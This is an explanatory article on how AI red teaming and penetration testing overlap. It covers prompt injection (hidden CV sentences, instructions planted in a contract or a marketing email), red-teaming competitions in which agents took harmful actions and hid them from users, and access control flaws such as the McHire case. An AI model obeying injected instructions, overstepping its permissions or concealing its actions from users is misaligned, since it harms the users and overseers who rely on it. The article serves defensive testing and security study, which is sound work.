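# Techniques shared by AI red teaming and penetration testing: prompt injection, access control testing, API exploitation and data exposure

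## Penetration tests, AI red teaming and the systems they test

A penetration test is an authorised, scoped attempt to find and exploit security flaws in a system and prove their effect. AI red teaming is adversarial testing of an AI system for security failures and for harmful or unintended behaviour, such as abusive text or dangerous advice. Penetration testing is a long-established part of information security, while AI red teaming is much newer. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) recall in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that few people in AI without a military or security background knew the term when ChatGPT came out in November 2022.

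Penetration testers and AI red teamers now often both test large language model (LLM) applications, which send text to an LLM and use its output. They share four techniques. Prompt injection uses text to make a model depart from its developer's instructions. Access control testing checks whether a person or program can reach something without authorization. API exploitation abuses the interfaces through which programs send each other requests. Data exposure testing looks for information that reaches people who should not have it.

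### What the terms mean

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *penetration testing* lists seven definitions from different documents. In the definition from NIST's main catalogue of security controls, assessors "typically working under specific constraints" try to circumvent or defeat the security features of a system. According to the fuller text on the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's page *NIST 800-53 CA-8*, these constraints are time, resources and skills, and penetration testing goes beyond automated scanning for known flaws. According to another of the seven definitions, most penetration tests look for combinations of vulnerabilities that can give more access than any single one.

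Cyber red teaming tests a whole organisation. NIST defines a *red team* as a group authorised to emulate a potential adversary's capabilities against an enterprise, partly to show what works for the defenders. It defines a *red team exercise* as a simulated attempt to compromise an organisation's missions or business processes. A penetration tester examining a payroll website would report every serious vulnerability in it. A red team emulating a particular criminal group might leave the website alone, trick an employee into giving up a password, and record how long it took anyone to notice. Majumdar and colleagues trace the colour to *Kriegsspiel*, a war game the Prussian army adopted in 1812, which used blue pieces for Prussian forces and red for the enemy.

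"Red teaming" has a looser meaning in AI. NIST's entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming* defines it as organised testing that looks for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in an AI system. Testers often work with the system's developers and under controlled conditions. The definition doesn't require them to emulate an adversary, and a "flaw" could be a missing permission check or a racist joke. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) found that significant questions remain about what the practice is and how it relates to conventional red teaming.

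People use the term "AI red teaming" for two rather different activities. One is probing a model for harmful output. At the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023, thousands of attendees tried to make eight language models misbehave, for example by confidently giving a wrong answer to a mathematics problem or revealing a fake credit card number. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, pointed out that year that such probing may involve no hacking, and that it emphasises safety (preventing harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors). The other activity is attacking the whole system, by stealing the model, tampering with its training data, or using a connected plugin to steal data the model can access.

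When CSET's researchers returned to the conference a year later, they found that most people there used "AI red-teaming" as shorthand for testing by prompts, while attendees with a security background still associated red teaming with breaking into networks (CSET, 2024). CSET thought the two types of test need different environments and expertise, and "can't be substituted for each other". Majumdar and colleagues similarly distinguish model-level from system-level red teaming, but they define the system level broadly. It starts at the inception of a project, when the team should ask whether the problem needs AI at all.

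An official vocabulary may come from a technical specification on AI red teaming planned by the standards bodies ISO and IEC. Its scope includes definitions, but it was still under development in January 2026, according to *Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series* (2026) by SGS, a testing and certification company. In the meantime, saying that someone "red-teamed" a product conveys little without specifying the target and the kind of failure the testers were looking for.

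Authorised testing of any of these kinds depends on rules of engagement. NIST's entry *Rules of Engagement (ROE)* describes them as detailed guidelines and constraints for carrying out a security test. The parties agree on them before the test starts, and they authorise the testers to carry out defined activities without further permission. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) says they usually contain the scope, the threat model (which attackers the test assumes, with what goals and resources), the legal terms, red lines to prevent accidental losses, and a timetable for disclosing and fixing what the team finds.

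Permission to test is more complicated for AI systems. Sinha and colleagues note that the usage policies of leading model providers often do not protect good-faith security research. A firm can therefore authorise an attack on its own assistant but not on the underlying model if another company runs it. The work can also harm testers, who may spend days reading abusive or disturbing output. Sinha and colleagues recommend planning for that exposure and for recovery services.

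### One request through an LLM application

Where to test an application depends on how its parts connect. Suppose an employee asks a company's assistant to find the late-delivery terms in a supplier's contract and email a summary to a colleague. The request crosses several trust boundaries, which are points where data or requests pass between parties with different rights and should be checked.

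1. The employee's browser sends the request to the application's API (application programming interface), the set of requests that the application accepts from other programs. A gateway checks who the user is and how many requests the account has made. This is the user boundary. The sender controls everything that arrives here, including fields that the web page never displays.

2. The application's own code, often known as the orchestrator, takes over. It loads the earlier conversation and the system prompt, which holds the developer's instructions and is normally hidden from the user.

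3. A retriever searches the company's documents for passages about the supplier. Fetching documents and adding them to the model's input before it answers is retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The retriever searches an index that an ingestion pipeline built beforehand. The pipeline collected files from shared drives and wikis, cut them into chunks, and converted each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that places passages of similar meaning close together. The ingestion boundary lies where documents enter the pipeline, because anyone who can edit a wiki page or upload a file can place text in the model's later input. The retrieval boundary lies between the index and the user: the search should return only chunks that this employee has the right to read.

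4. The orchestrator joins the system prompt, the employee's request, the retrieved chunks and a description of the available tools into the context, which is all the text the model receives for one response. People with very different rights wrote these pieces. Developers can mark where each piece begins and ends, and can train a model to give some pieces priority, but nothing inside the model enforces the divisions as strictly as an operating system enforces file permissions.

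5. The orchestrator sends the context to the model, which often runs on another company's servers behind that company's API. At this provider boundary the contract text leaves the firm. The key that authorises the call is a secret that the firm has to protect as well.

6. The model returns a tool call, which is a request that surrounding software run a function, in this case one that sends an email to a given address. The model only produces text, and other software carries out the action. At the tool boundary, that software should check whether this employee may send this content to this recipient. Many applications connect their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools and data.

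7. The result of the tool call goes back into the context and the model runs again. A mail tool may return only a confirmation. A browsing tool returns a web page that a stranger may have written, so the tool boundary needs checks on what comes in as well as on what goes out.

8. The final answer passes through any output filters to the employee's browser, which displays its links, images and formatting. This is the output boundary. A browser or another program that handles the model's text as trusted code can turn a bad answer into a conventional security flaw. The application usually keeps a copy of the whole exchange in its logs, which then need protection of their own.

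An agent is a model that chooses and carries out actions through tools, often over many steps, so the middle of this sequence becomes a loop. Some agents also store notes for later sessions, and harmful text saved in those notes can remain after the conversation that introduced it ends. Others delegate work to other agents, which adds a boundary wherever one agent accepts a message from another.

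Testers divide the same structure into layers. *AI security testing*, published by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation, lists five layers for a RAG system: ingestion, indexing, retrieval, prompt assembly and output. It lists four for an agent: the model's reasoning, tool execution, infrastructure, and communication between agents. Its introduction treats penetration testing as conventional security work, separate from AI security testing, but the four agent layers later appear under the heading of penetration testing, with prompt injection as their first item. The inconsistency is understandable, because in a system like the company assistant, a tester who follows an attack from a poisoned document to an unauthorised email has to do both kinds of testing.

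### Common ground and differences

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) gives the fullest official comparison. It compares generative AI testing with traditional red teaming, so not all of it applies to a penetration test of one website. Both kinds of team study how a system should work and how someone could misuse it. They examine every layer from hardware to application logic, emulate attackers, exploit weaknesses to learn their impact, check whether existing defences hold, and escalate findings through the organisation's normal channels. Other teams usually make the repairs.

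Examining every layer matters most in practice because an attack on an AI product need not depend on a weakness in the model. The guide's example is a set of exploits against Microsoft's Copilot, presented at the Black Hat conference in 2024, which exposed sensitive data largely through weak search permissions rather than through the model. A team that only sent the model hostile prompts and graded the answers could have missed the cause. OWASP therefore splits an engagement (one agreed piece of testing work) into four phases, covering the model, the implementation around it (such as guardrails and retrieval data), the wider system, and how people and agents behave once the product is running.

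Penetration testing and AI red teaming differ clearly in the harms they cover. OWASP says traditional testing concentrates on technical weaknesses, while generative AI testing also covers bias, harmful content and misinformation. OWASP also counts the model itself as a possible adversary, and asks teams to take the position of an affected user as well as that of an attacker. If an assistant gives a distressed person dangerous advice, an AI red team would report it, but a penetration tester ordinarily would not, since there may have been no intruder, stolen data or broken access rule. Describing traditional work as technical is a little too narrow, since cyber red teams have long used impersonation and phishing, but those teams were not concerned with harms that fall on the public more than on the organisation under test.

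A second difference is that a language model can give different answers to the same input, so a single trial shows little about how it usually behaves. If an attack works on 2 per cent of independent attempts, a tester who tries it ten times has about an 82 per cent chance of seeing it fail every time (0.98¹⁰). OWASP therefore calls for statistically rigorous testing, with larger and more varied sets of test data than traditional testing needs.

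This affects what counts as success. In OWASP's example of a traditional result, a tester either stole a domain administrator's credentials or did not. With a model that is right a little over 90 per cent of the time, a team has to decide whether a bad answer is an ordinary error or the effect of an attack. The guide shifts the emphasis from single breaches to statistical thresholds and continuous monitoring. The organisers of the 2024 exercise at DEF CON had to set such a threshold. They defined a flaw as behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document describing how the model and its guardrails should behave, and required participants to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad output. A team of judges still spent the weekend assessing the reports by hand.

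The contrast between penetration testing and AI red teaming is weaker for AI systems that can take actions. One unauthorised payment is a loss, however many other attempts failed, and a penetration tester who triggers it once under controlled conditions has shown that the vulnerability exists. The success rate is still useful because it indicates how many tries an attacker would need. OWASP's *AI security testing* says testers should report rates instead of a single pass or fail, and should not dismiss a high-impact result just because it was rare.

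### What the research literature covers

Although the disciplines share this much, Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, found hardly any overlap between the two disciplines' publications. They drew on an earlier review from the university's Software Engineering Institute, *What Can GenAI Red-Teaming Learn from Cyber Red-Teaming?*, and compared 99 papers on AI red teaming with 69 on cyber red teaming by which stages of an engagement each paper mentioned.

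All 99 AI papers reported an attack on an AI component. None reported pre-engagement work (agreeing on goals and rules with the system's owner), scanning for reachable machines and services, vulnerability analysis (establishing which weaknesses an attacker could use) or the exploitation of conventional software. The 69 cyber papers covered the stages of an engagement better, but none described a team exploiting an AI component. Sinha and colleagues conclude that the two communities work mostly apart, and argue that AI red teaming should therefore become a specialised branch of cyber red teaming.

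The zeros reflect only what researchers wrote down. Penetration testers and corporate red teams deliver most of their reports to clients in confidence, so only a small and atypical part of their work appears in journals and at conferences. Academic researchers also tend to leave out steps that produce no new result. A paper on a new way of attacking a model may omit rules of engagement because the researchers ran the model on their own machines and didn't need anyone's permission.

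The stages used in the comparison are those common in the cyber papers, which gives the cyber side an advantage. The AI papers were collected because they are about attacking AI, so their focus on AI targets is expected. Research also trails practice by a year or more. The count does support the narrower conclusion that a newcomer who learned either discipline from its research papers would find almost nothing in them about the other half of the company assistant.

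Evidence from outside the journals suggests more mixing. In 2023 CSET described published accounts of red teaming at Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA that included adversarial security testing of both prompt-based applications and the underlying models. The companies were describing their own work, and CSET warned that others may lack the money or security staff to do the same. Guidance has also moved in this direction. OWASP released a longer *GenAI Red Teaming Manual* in 2026, which has eight phases according to NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to it. The first phase includes rules of engagement and the third includes a map of trust boundaries, so an AI red team that follows the manual will do some of the preparatory work missing from the 99 papers.

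Many teams now do both penetration testing and AI red teaming, and OWASP advises that anyone testing agents should have expertise in machine learning and offensive security. The columns below therefore separate two lines of questioning, though the same person may pursue both.

| Technique | What a penetration tester typically asks | What an AI red team typically asks |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Can hostile text lead the application to cross a trust boundary, for instance by running a tool on an outsider's behalf? | How often does the model depart from its instructions, with what kinds of input, and what harm follows? |
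| Access control testing | Does the server refuse a request that this account has no right to make? | Can someone use the agent's rights to reach data or actions that their own account does not allow? |
| API exploitation | Does each interface check identity, input and volume of use? | What can someone with access to the interface learn about the model, or make it do, that the normal product would prevent? |
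| Data exposure | Which records, files or keys can an unauthorised person obtain, and through which flaw? | What does the model disclose from its training data, its context or retrieved documents, and how reliably? |

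## Prompt injection

Prompt injection got its name in 2022, by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases that web developers have largely learned to prevent. In both attacks, text that should only be data ends up acting as an instruction. But the fix for SQL injection does not work for language models, so testers and developers have to treat prompt injection as a risk they can reduce but not remove.

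### One stream of text

Once the company assistant's orchestrator has assembled the context, including the relevant parts of the supplier's contract, software converts the context into tokens, which are numbers standing for words or pieces of words. The model uses the whole sequence to calculate how likely each possible next token is. The software picks one, adds it to the end and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

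The markers that developers place between the pieces are also tokens in the same sequence, and they affect the answer as the sentences of the contract do, by shifting probabilities. Nothing in this process checks whether a sentence that influenced the answer came from someone authorized to give instructions.

Databases had a similar weakness. Websites send requests to their databases in a language called SQL, and many early sites built these requests by pasting visitors' text directly into a command. Someone who typed SQL instead of a surname could change what the command did, and could sometimes copy or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries solved this. The programmer writes a command with a blank for the visitor's text, and the database parses the command before filling the blank, so the text can't change the command's structure. If the text contains SQL, the database searches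 for it as a surname instead of running it.

David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), warns security professionals in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* against treating prompt injection as a form of SQL injection. He points out that a database engine handles instructions and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the difference, whereas a language model only predicts the next token. The post describes a recruitment system that asks a model to score CVs, and a candidate who hides a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model receives both the recruiter's criteria and the candidate's sentence as text that comes before its answer, and the software has no separate field that would force the model to treat the CV only as data.

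David C's post concludes that prompt injection in current language models may never have a complete fix of the kind that SQL injection has, though it presents this as a strong possibility, not a proof. The lack of a guarantee does not imply a high failure rate. A model could follow injected instructions only once in a million attempts and still lack the boundary between instructions and data that a database has. That rate might be acceptable for an assistant with a few dozen users, but not for a service that processes billions of documents, some of them written by attackers who can keep trying.

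The NCSC is worried partly because of the history of SQL injection. Researchers described the attack in the 1990s, but according to David C it peaked around 2010, when SQL had become a core part of many websites and few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of breaches to bring better defaults. Companies are now adding generative AI to most of their applications, and unlike with SQL injection, developers have no complete fix available.

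Steve Wilson, who founded OWASP's list of the main security risks in LLM applications, told the software security company ReversingLabs that prompt injection had at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which developers could mostly avoid by taking enough care. He now considers prompt injection unavoidable.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

In direct prompt injection, the user types the text that makes the model depart from the developer's instructions. A customer might get a car dealer's chatbot to quote a price the dealer never authorised. Because the attacker is the user, the damage depends mostly on what the application lets that user access and whether the firm has to honour the chatbot's statements.

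In indirect prompt injection, a third party puts instructions in content that the model later reads, such as a web page, an email or a file in a code repository. The attacker needs no account with the application. The victim is usually the user, whose rights the attacker tries to exploit. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) credits Perez and Ribeiro (2022) and Greshake and colleagues (2023) with formally distinguishing direct from indirect injection. Research on indirect injection generally starts from Greshake and colleagues' paper, and security researchers have since shown that the attack works against many commercial products.

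Injected instructions can be invisible to people and can arrive in forms other than text. According to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a summary of the latest OWASP list by the software company Respan, the entry on injection now covers instructions in images, audio, tool results and an agent's saved memory. An instruction in an agent's memory or a shared document store can affect every later session that loads it.

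Jailbreaking means getting a model to produce content that its maker trained it to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The maker's rule applies in every product that uses the model. Prompt injection overrides the instructions of one application, and the result might be harmless elsewhere. For example, a promise of a full refund is a problem only if it comes from a shop that did not mean to offer one.

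One message can be both a prompt injection and a jailbreak, and people use the terms loosely. OWASP's test procedure for prompt injection includes jailbreak attempts among its inputs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that OWASP's 2026 definition also covers a legitimate user whose input changes the model's behaviour in a way the developer did not intend, so an injection does not need an attacker. The distinction is still useful for fixing the problem. Only the model's maker can retrain it to refuse requests for weapon instructions, while the developer of an email assistant can remove its ability to send mail to strangers.

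### How testers look for it

OWASP's published procedure begins with the routes by which untrusted text can reach the model. For the company assistant, these include the employee's message, the internal wiki, the supplier's contract, any web page a tool fetches and, if the assistant works with other agents, their messages. Testers examine each route separately because a filter on the message box may not cover a document that arrives through the retriever.

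When an attack through a document fails, the model may have resisted the instruction, or the retriever may never have returned the document. OWASP therefore recommends sending test documents through the real ingestion pipeline and confirming that the retriever finds them before drawing any conclusion about the model.

Testers also have to decide beforehand which outcome is unacceptable in the product and how they will detect it. Depending on the product, it could be a customer's phone number in an answer, or a downstream effect such as a changed record or an email in the outbox. OWASP considers checks on downstream effects generally more effective than scanning the model's text. Offensive or misleading answers are harder to detect automatically and may need a person or another model to judge them.

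The test should use the same model version, system prompt, tools and permissions as the production system, with the filters switched on. OWASP also wants testers to first confirm that the protections work under ordinary conditions. Otherwise they cannot tell whether a control failed under attack or never worked.

The severity of the result and the likelihood of the attack determine whether a successful injection counts as a failed test. OWASP tells testers to assume that attackers know the published methods, so an attack is likely wherever an attacker can type to the model directly. The likelihood of indirect injection depends on whether someone can get text into the data the model reads without being noticed. An attack that works but sets off an alert may be tolerable if staff would respond in time. If the team never tested the wiki, the report should list that as a finding, because the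 client might otherwise assume the wiki was tested and passed.

OWASP separates single-turn from multi-turn tests. A single-turn test presents one message or document and checks what the model does, while a multi-turn test continues the conversation. A model that resists isolated messages may still violate its safety constraints later in a long session, for example by the tenth turn.

Spreading an attack over several messages can help it succeed. The model's earlier answers become part of its context, so a small departure from its instructions can make the next one look consistent with the conversation. A filter that examines messages one at a time may find nothing wrong with any of them. The user can also adapt each message to the model's previous answer.

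An attacker who writes a hostile web page often can't see how the model responds to it. A single-turn test therefore simulates many indirect attacks fairly realistically, but it is a poor simulation of a determined user. It is also less adequate for agents, since one request may lead an agent through dozens of tool results.

### What counts as a finding

Suppose a tester adds a sentence to the supplier's contract, and the company assistant calls its mail tool to send the contract to an outside address. The tool rejects the call because it only accepts recipients within the company. A penetration tester would probably record that the control held, but an AI red team would probably record a failure, because the model followed an instruction planted in the contract and may be connected to a tool without that restriction in another product.

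Penetration testers use prompt injection to gain access, and their report has to show that something crossed a trust boundary or that the system performed an unauthorised action. Good evidence would be an email received in an outside mailbox, together with a log showing whose permissions the assistant used to send it. The model's output alone is weak evidence, since a model can generate a false statement that it sent an email, or a convincing password that never existed.

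The red team can treat the changed behaviour itself as a finding. The team wants to know how often it happens, through which channels, and whether it depends on the model version or the length of the conversation. The hidden sentence in the NCSC's CV example would count as a finding, even though the candidate gains no access to the recruiter's files.

Different people act on the two reports. The penetration tester's finding normally goes to whoever maintains the tool or its permissions, and a retest can show whether the server now refuses the request. In response to the red team's finding, a developer may rewrite the system prompt or change the model, or the model's maker may train it further. When the team repeats its test, it gets a new success rate, which may be much lower but still above zero.

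### Competitions and benchmarks

Most published experiments measure the model's behaviour, which is what red teams test. AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues released in 2024, was an early benchmark for indirect injection against agents that call tools, but it did not cover agents that write code or operate a computer through its screen. Any fixed benchmark also becomes outdated quickly, because developers can train against its attacks while attackers move on to new ones. Competitions partly avoid this problem by paying people to find attacks that currently work.

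*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) describes a large red-teaming competition that the security company Gray Swan AI ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes by attacking agents built on 22 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Each of the 44 scenarios had simulated tools, a policy for the agent to follow and a definition of a violation. In one, an assistant with access to medical records was not supposed to disclose another patient's data. AI judges first decided whether an attack had succeeded, and experts heard appeals.

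Participants made about 1.8 million attempts and caused more than 62,000 policy violations. Every model broke the rules in every scenario at least some of the time. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's defined goal, was much higher for indirect than for direct injection:

| Type of violation | Direct injection | Indirect injection |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosing confidential information | 7.8% | 29.8% |
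| Adopting goals that conflict with the agent's guidelines | 7.0% | no data |
| Producing prohibited content | 4.8% | 15.9% |
| Taking a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% |
| All | 5.7% | 27.1% |

The gap is largest for prohibited actions, where indirect attacks succeeded almost nine times as often as direct ones. This is consistent with models resisting malicious instructions better when they come from a user than when they come from a document. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the channel, because participants chose where to spend their effort and the scenarios differed in more than the source of the text.

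Zou and colleagues define the success rate by user sessions, not individual attempts. The overall rate in their table is 12.7 per cent, but 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts is only about 3.4 per cent. Comparing the 12.7 per cent figure with another competition's rate per attempt would give a false impression of progress.

The competition also gave little evidence that better models alone would solve the problem. More capable models tended to be somewhat more resistant, but the relationship was weak and had clear exceptions. For example, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini had similar capabilities but very different attack success rates. More time to reason helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet slightly and o3-mini hardly at all. When Zou and colleagues reused a selection of successful attacks on 19 models, including some that had not taken part, a single query produced violations in 20 to 60 per cent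 of scenarios, and most models approached 100 per cent within ten queries. Those attacks had already worked on at least one model, so these figures show how well attacks transfer between models, not how often a new attack succeeds.

Gray Swan's later competition, which Dziemian and colleagues reported in March 2026, concentrated on indirect injection. Attacks still had to make the agent perform a harmful action, but in nearly every scenario the agent's final answer also had to give the user no sign that anything had gone wrong. In one scenario, an assistant checked a user's inbox for urgent messages. The attacker controlled a marketing email and tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, which would still look ordinary to the user.

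Of the 41 scenarios, 18 involved agents using tools such as shopping or healthcare software, 15 involved coding agents, and 8 involved agents operating a screen. In most cases a program checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a model then scored the final answer for concealment. The 464 participants made 271,588 distinct attempts against 13 models, of which 8,648 (about 3.2 per cent) succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so the participants did not seem to be running out of attacks that worked.

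Dziemian and colleagues call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, but that is too strong. The scoring generally excluded successful attacks that left visible traces, though some of those attacks would do real damage before the user noticed, and the organisers switched off extended reasoning for most of the models. The rates probably do overstate how often an untargeted malicious web page would succeed, because participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action they had to cause. A real attacker would usually lack these advantages. Many of the co-authors work for companies whose models were tested, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, but participants saw only anonymised model names, which limited any bias in their choice of targets.

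Some later results are much better. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) cites a test of browser agents in which attackers got several tries at each scenario. They succeeded in 49.36 per cent of scenarios against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and in 1.29 per cent against its successor, Sonnet 4.6. The same paper lists another benchmark of web agents in which attack success averaged 25 per cent across six models, with 13 per cent for GPT-5 and 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. The tests used different attacks and counted results differently, so the models cannot be ranked together using these numbers. Developers have released newer models since then, and a team testing a product in late 2026 needs results for the version it runs.

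A low attack success rate on a known set of attacks can also be misleading, because attackers who adapt to a published defence can often get past it, even when no attack succeeded in its designers' tests.

### The 2026 OWASP ranking

OWASP has placed prompt injection first in all three editions of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Before 2026, the ranking relied on practitioners' judgement alone. For the edition published in early August 2026, OWASP also collected 7,714 incident records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. ReversingLabs reports that the team sorted the records with automatic classifiers, and that 6,639 of them, about 86 per cent, had enough detail to classify. OWASP based three-quarters of each risk's position on the practitioners' vote and one quarter on the incidents, so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the judgement of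 hundreds of people.

Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but on incident data alone it would not have made the top ten. The vote and the incident data also differed sharply on misinformation, which ranked near the bottom in the vote and near the top in the incident data. They gave similar results for some other risks. Sensitive information disclosure stayed in second place, and excessive agency, which means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than it needs, rose from sixth to third.

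OWASP's explanation is that "teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database". According to *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) by Invicti, which sells security testing software, OWASP calls this a "defense effect". Invicti goes further and says the low count means the defences are working. This could be partly true, since attack rates have fallen for some models and a company that blocks an attack has little reason to publish it.

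However, the incident count alone cannot establish this explanation. OWASP reads a low count as support for putting injection first, but a high count would have supported that too. Effective defences, poor reporting and a lack of interest among attackers would all produce few public records. Wilson also told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their techniques faster than models are learning to detect them, which fits awkwardly with the idea that defences are succeeding. Both could be true if the main defences lie outside the model, but the incident records do not show that they do.

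There is good reason to suspect that prompt injection is under-reported. Vulnerability databases mostly describe flaws in particular versions of particular products, which a supplier can patch. An injection that works on some attempts, through a document the attacker later deletes, is hard to describe in those terms. In remarks Malware News carried in 2024, Wilson said that the descriptions in CVE, the main public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, did not suit the risks the project was seeing in language models. The records may have improved since then, and Wilson considers the 2026 collection the first large enough to influence the ranking, but that collection still draws on databases of this kind.

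Victims may also not report an attack because they never notice it. Dziemian and colleagues collected thousands of attacks in which an agent did something harmful and then gave the user an ordinary answer. Someone who missed a contract deadline after such an attack might blame a bad summary. A confidently false answer is much easier to notice, which could help explain why misinformation ranks so high in the incident data.

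Classification may also affect the ranking. If injected text causes an assistant to leak a customer file, a reporter may record the leak without discovering its cause, and the incident could easily be classified as information disclosure or excessive agency. The published accounts do not show how often this happened, if at all, so the ranking cannot be corrected for it.

Under-reporting therefore seems at least as good an explanation for the low incident count as successful defence, and both probably contribute. Companies' logs of blocked attempts would be better evidence, as would a comparison of incidents at well-defended and poorly defended organisations. If defences explain the low count, successful attacks should be concentrated where defences are weak. Until someone collects such data, first place in the ranking mainly indicates what practitioners worry about and does not measure the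 probability that a particular application will suffer an injection.

### Remedies in the model and around it

Some remedies are meant to make the model better at ignoring injected instructions. David C cites Microsoft research which found that marking the data in the context makes injection harder. Developers can also train a model to resist injection. One method, SecAlign, uses preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to prefer the better one. The better answer deals with the user's request, and the worse one obeys the instruction in the data. A separate detector can examine text before the model receives it. Lists of forbidden phrases are a weak form of detection, because there are endless ways to express the same instruction.

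These measures can greatly reduce the success rate, as the results for Sonnet 4.6 suggest. They also protect answers that no permission system could check. For example, if a model only scores CVs and has no tools, an injected sentence can still change the score. But all of these measures leave some risk, and David C advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to stop prompt injection completely.

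The other remedies limit what happens when the model fails. David C describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning that an attacker may always be able to trick it into using privileges the attacker lacks. A designer should therefore assume that anyone who can get text into the context might control every tool the model can call at that moment. The resulting rule, which David C takes from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, is that a model's privileges should drop to those of the party whose text it is processing. For example, an assistant reading email from strangers should have no more power than the company would give those strangers.

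*The hardest AI security problems...* (Constantin, 2026) summarises similar advice from Wilson. Developers should give agents read-only tools where possible and make each request under the user's own limited identity. A policy check should sit between the model and the systems it can affect, and a person should approve actions that are hard to reverse. In the company assistant, ordinary code could restrict the mail tool to the colleague whom the employee named. A sentence in the contract could still spoil the summary, but it could not make the assistant send the summary to a competitor. Wilson works for Exabeam, a security company, and so has a commercial interest in the subject, but the NCSC, which has no product to sell, gives much the same advice.

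OWASP has made this approach central to its 2026 list. Its announcement (OWASP, 2026) quotes Wilson as saying that security should assume AI "will sometimes fail or be fooled" and put enforceable controls around it. This helps testers because they can check a rule in ordinary code without predicting every sentence that might influence a model.

Containment can make an assistant less useful, though. An assistant that cannot send mail while it reads a stranger's message cannot reply to that stranger by itself, which may be what it was bought to do. Human approval becomes less useful when people see so many requests that they accept them automatically, and OWASP advises testers to look for this fatigue. Larry Maccherone, the founder of the software company Lumenize, told ReversingLabs that companies may keep adding approval steps even though an agent behaves differently on every run and nobody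 can approve everything it does in advance. He would rather see systems that detect failures quickly and adapt. His criticism of relying on approvals alone is fair, but fast detection comes too late for a payment or disclosure that nobody can reverse.

Monitoring can support the other controls. An attacker will often need several attempts before an injection works, so a run of refused or malformed tool calls may reveal an attack before it succeeds. David C recommends logging enough to spot this, potentially including the model's full input and output. Some applications will remain too risky even with these controls, and the NCSC post suggests that a language model may be unsuitable for them.

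## Access control testing

Limits on what a fooled model can do only work if the surrounding software enforces them, and access control testing checks whether it does. Most of the method is older than language models, and several of the best-documented failures in AI products had nothing to do with the model.

### Identity, permission and isolation

Authentication establishes who is making a request, for example by checking a password or cryptographic key. Authorisation decides what the requester may do. Palo Alto Networks' *Broken Function Level Authorization* places authorisation between authentication and the business logic, which is the code that carries out the request. If an employee logs in with the right password, asks for a colleague's salary record and receives it, authentication has worked but authorisation has failed.

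Least privilege means giving people and programs only the rights their tasks require. For example, a tool that sends email should not have a key that can also delete the mailbox. This limits the damage when another control fails, so a tester may report an excessive right without finding a way to exploit it.

A provider that stores many customers' data on the same systems needs tenant isolation, which means that no customer, or tenant, can reach another's data. An administrator at one firm may have full access there but should have none at another firm. The server therefore has to check both the user's role and which tenant the user belongs to, and it can get one check right and the other wrong.

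### Objects and functions

OWASP keeps a separate Top 10 for APIs, last revised in 2023. Its first entry is broken object level authorisation, in which a request identifies an object, such as an order or a file, and the server returns it without checking that the user has a right to it. *API 01:2023 — Broken object level authorization* notes that the flaw is also known as an insecure direct object reference, or IDOR. It is common enough that the Australian and American cyber security authorities and the NSA jointly warned developers about it in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*.

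Testers usually look for missing authorisation checks by using two accounts whose records they know and confirming that the server refuses each account the other's records. The main remedy is to check authorisation on every request for data, using the identity in the server's session rather than one the user's browser supplies. Long random identifiers also help because they are hard to guess, but the check is still necessary because an identifier can leak through a shared link or a log.

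One of the largest known cases involving an AI product was of this kind. On McHire, a recruitment site used by 90 per cent of McDonald's franchisees, applicants chat with Olivia, a bot made by Paradox.ai. *Would you like an IDOR with that* describes what the security researchers Ian Carroll and Sam Curry found when they examined the site for a few hours in June 2025. They first tried prompt injection on Olivia, which failed, apparently because the bot could only give preset replies. They then found that a login page for Paradox staff accepted a default username and password, which made them administrators of a test restaurant. Paradox had set up that account in 2019, according to Communications of the ACM.

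From inside the test restaurant, Carroll and Curry found an internal API that returned any applicant's contact details and chat history when given that applicant's number. The server did not check whether the person had applied to the restaurant making the request. Someone could have read more than 64 million applicants' records this way. That total seems to come from the running number on the researchers' own test application, so it may count some people more than once. Paradox said that only five records were accessed, according to the AI Incident Database's *McHire* entry.

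Paradox disabled the password within two hours of the report and confirmed the next evening that it had fixed the rest. Changing the password alone would not have been enough, because anyone with a McHire account and access to an inbox, including a real restaurant's manager, could have exploited the API flaw. Paradox told Krebs on Security (2025) that its other clients' systems were not affected. A team that tested only by chatting with Olivia would have missed both the password and the API flaw.

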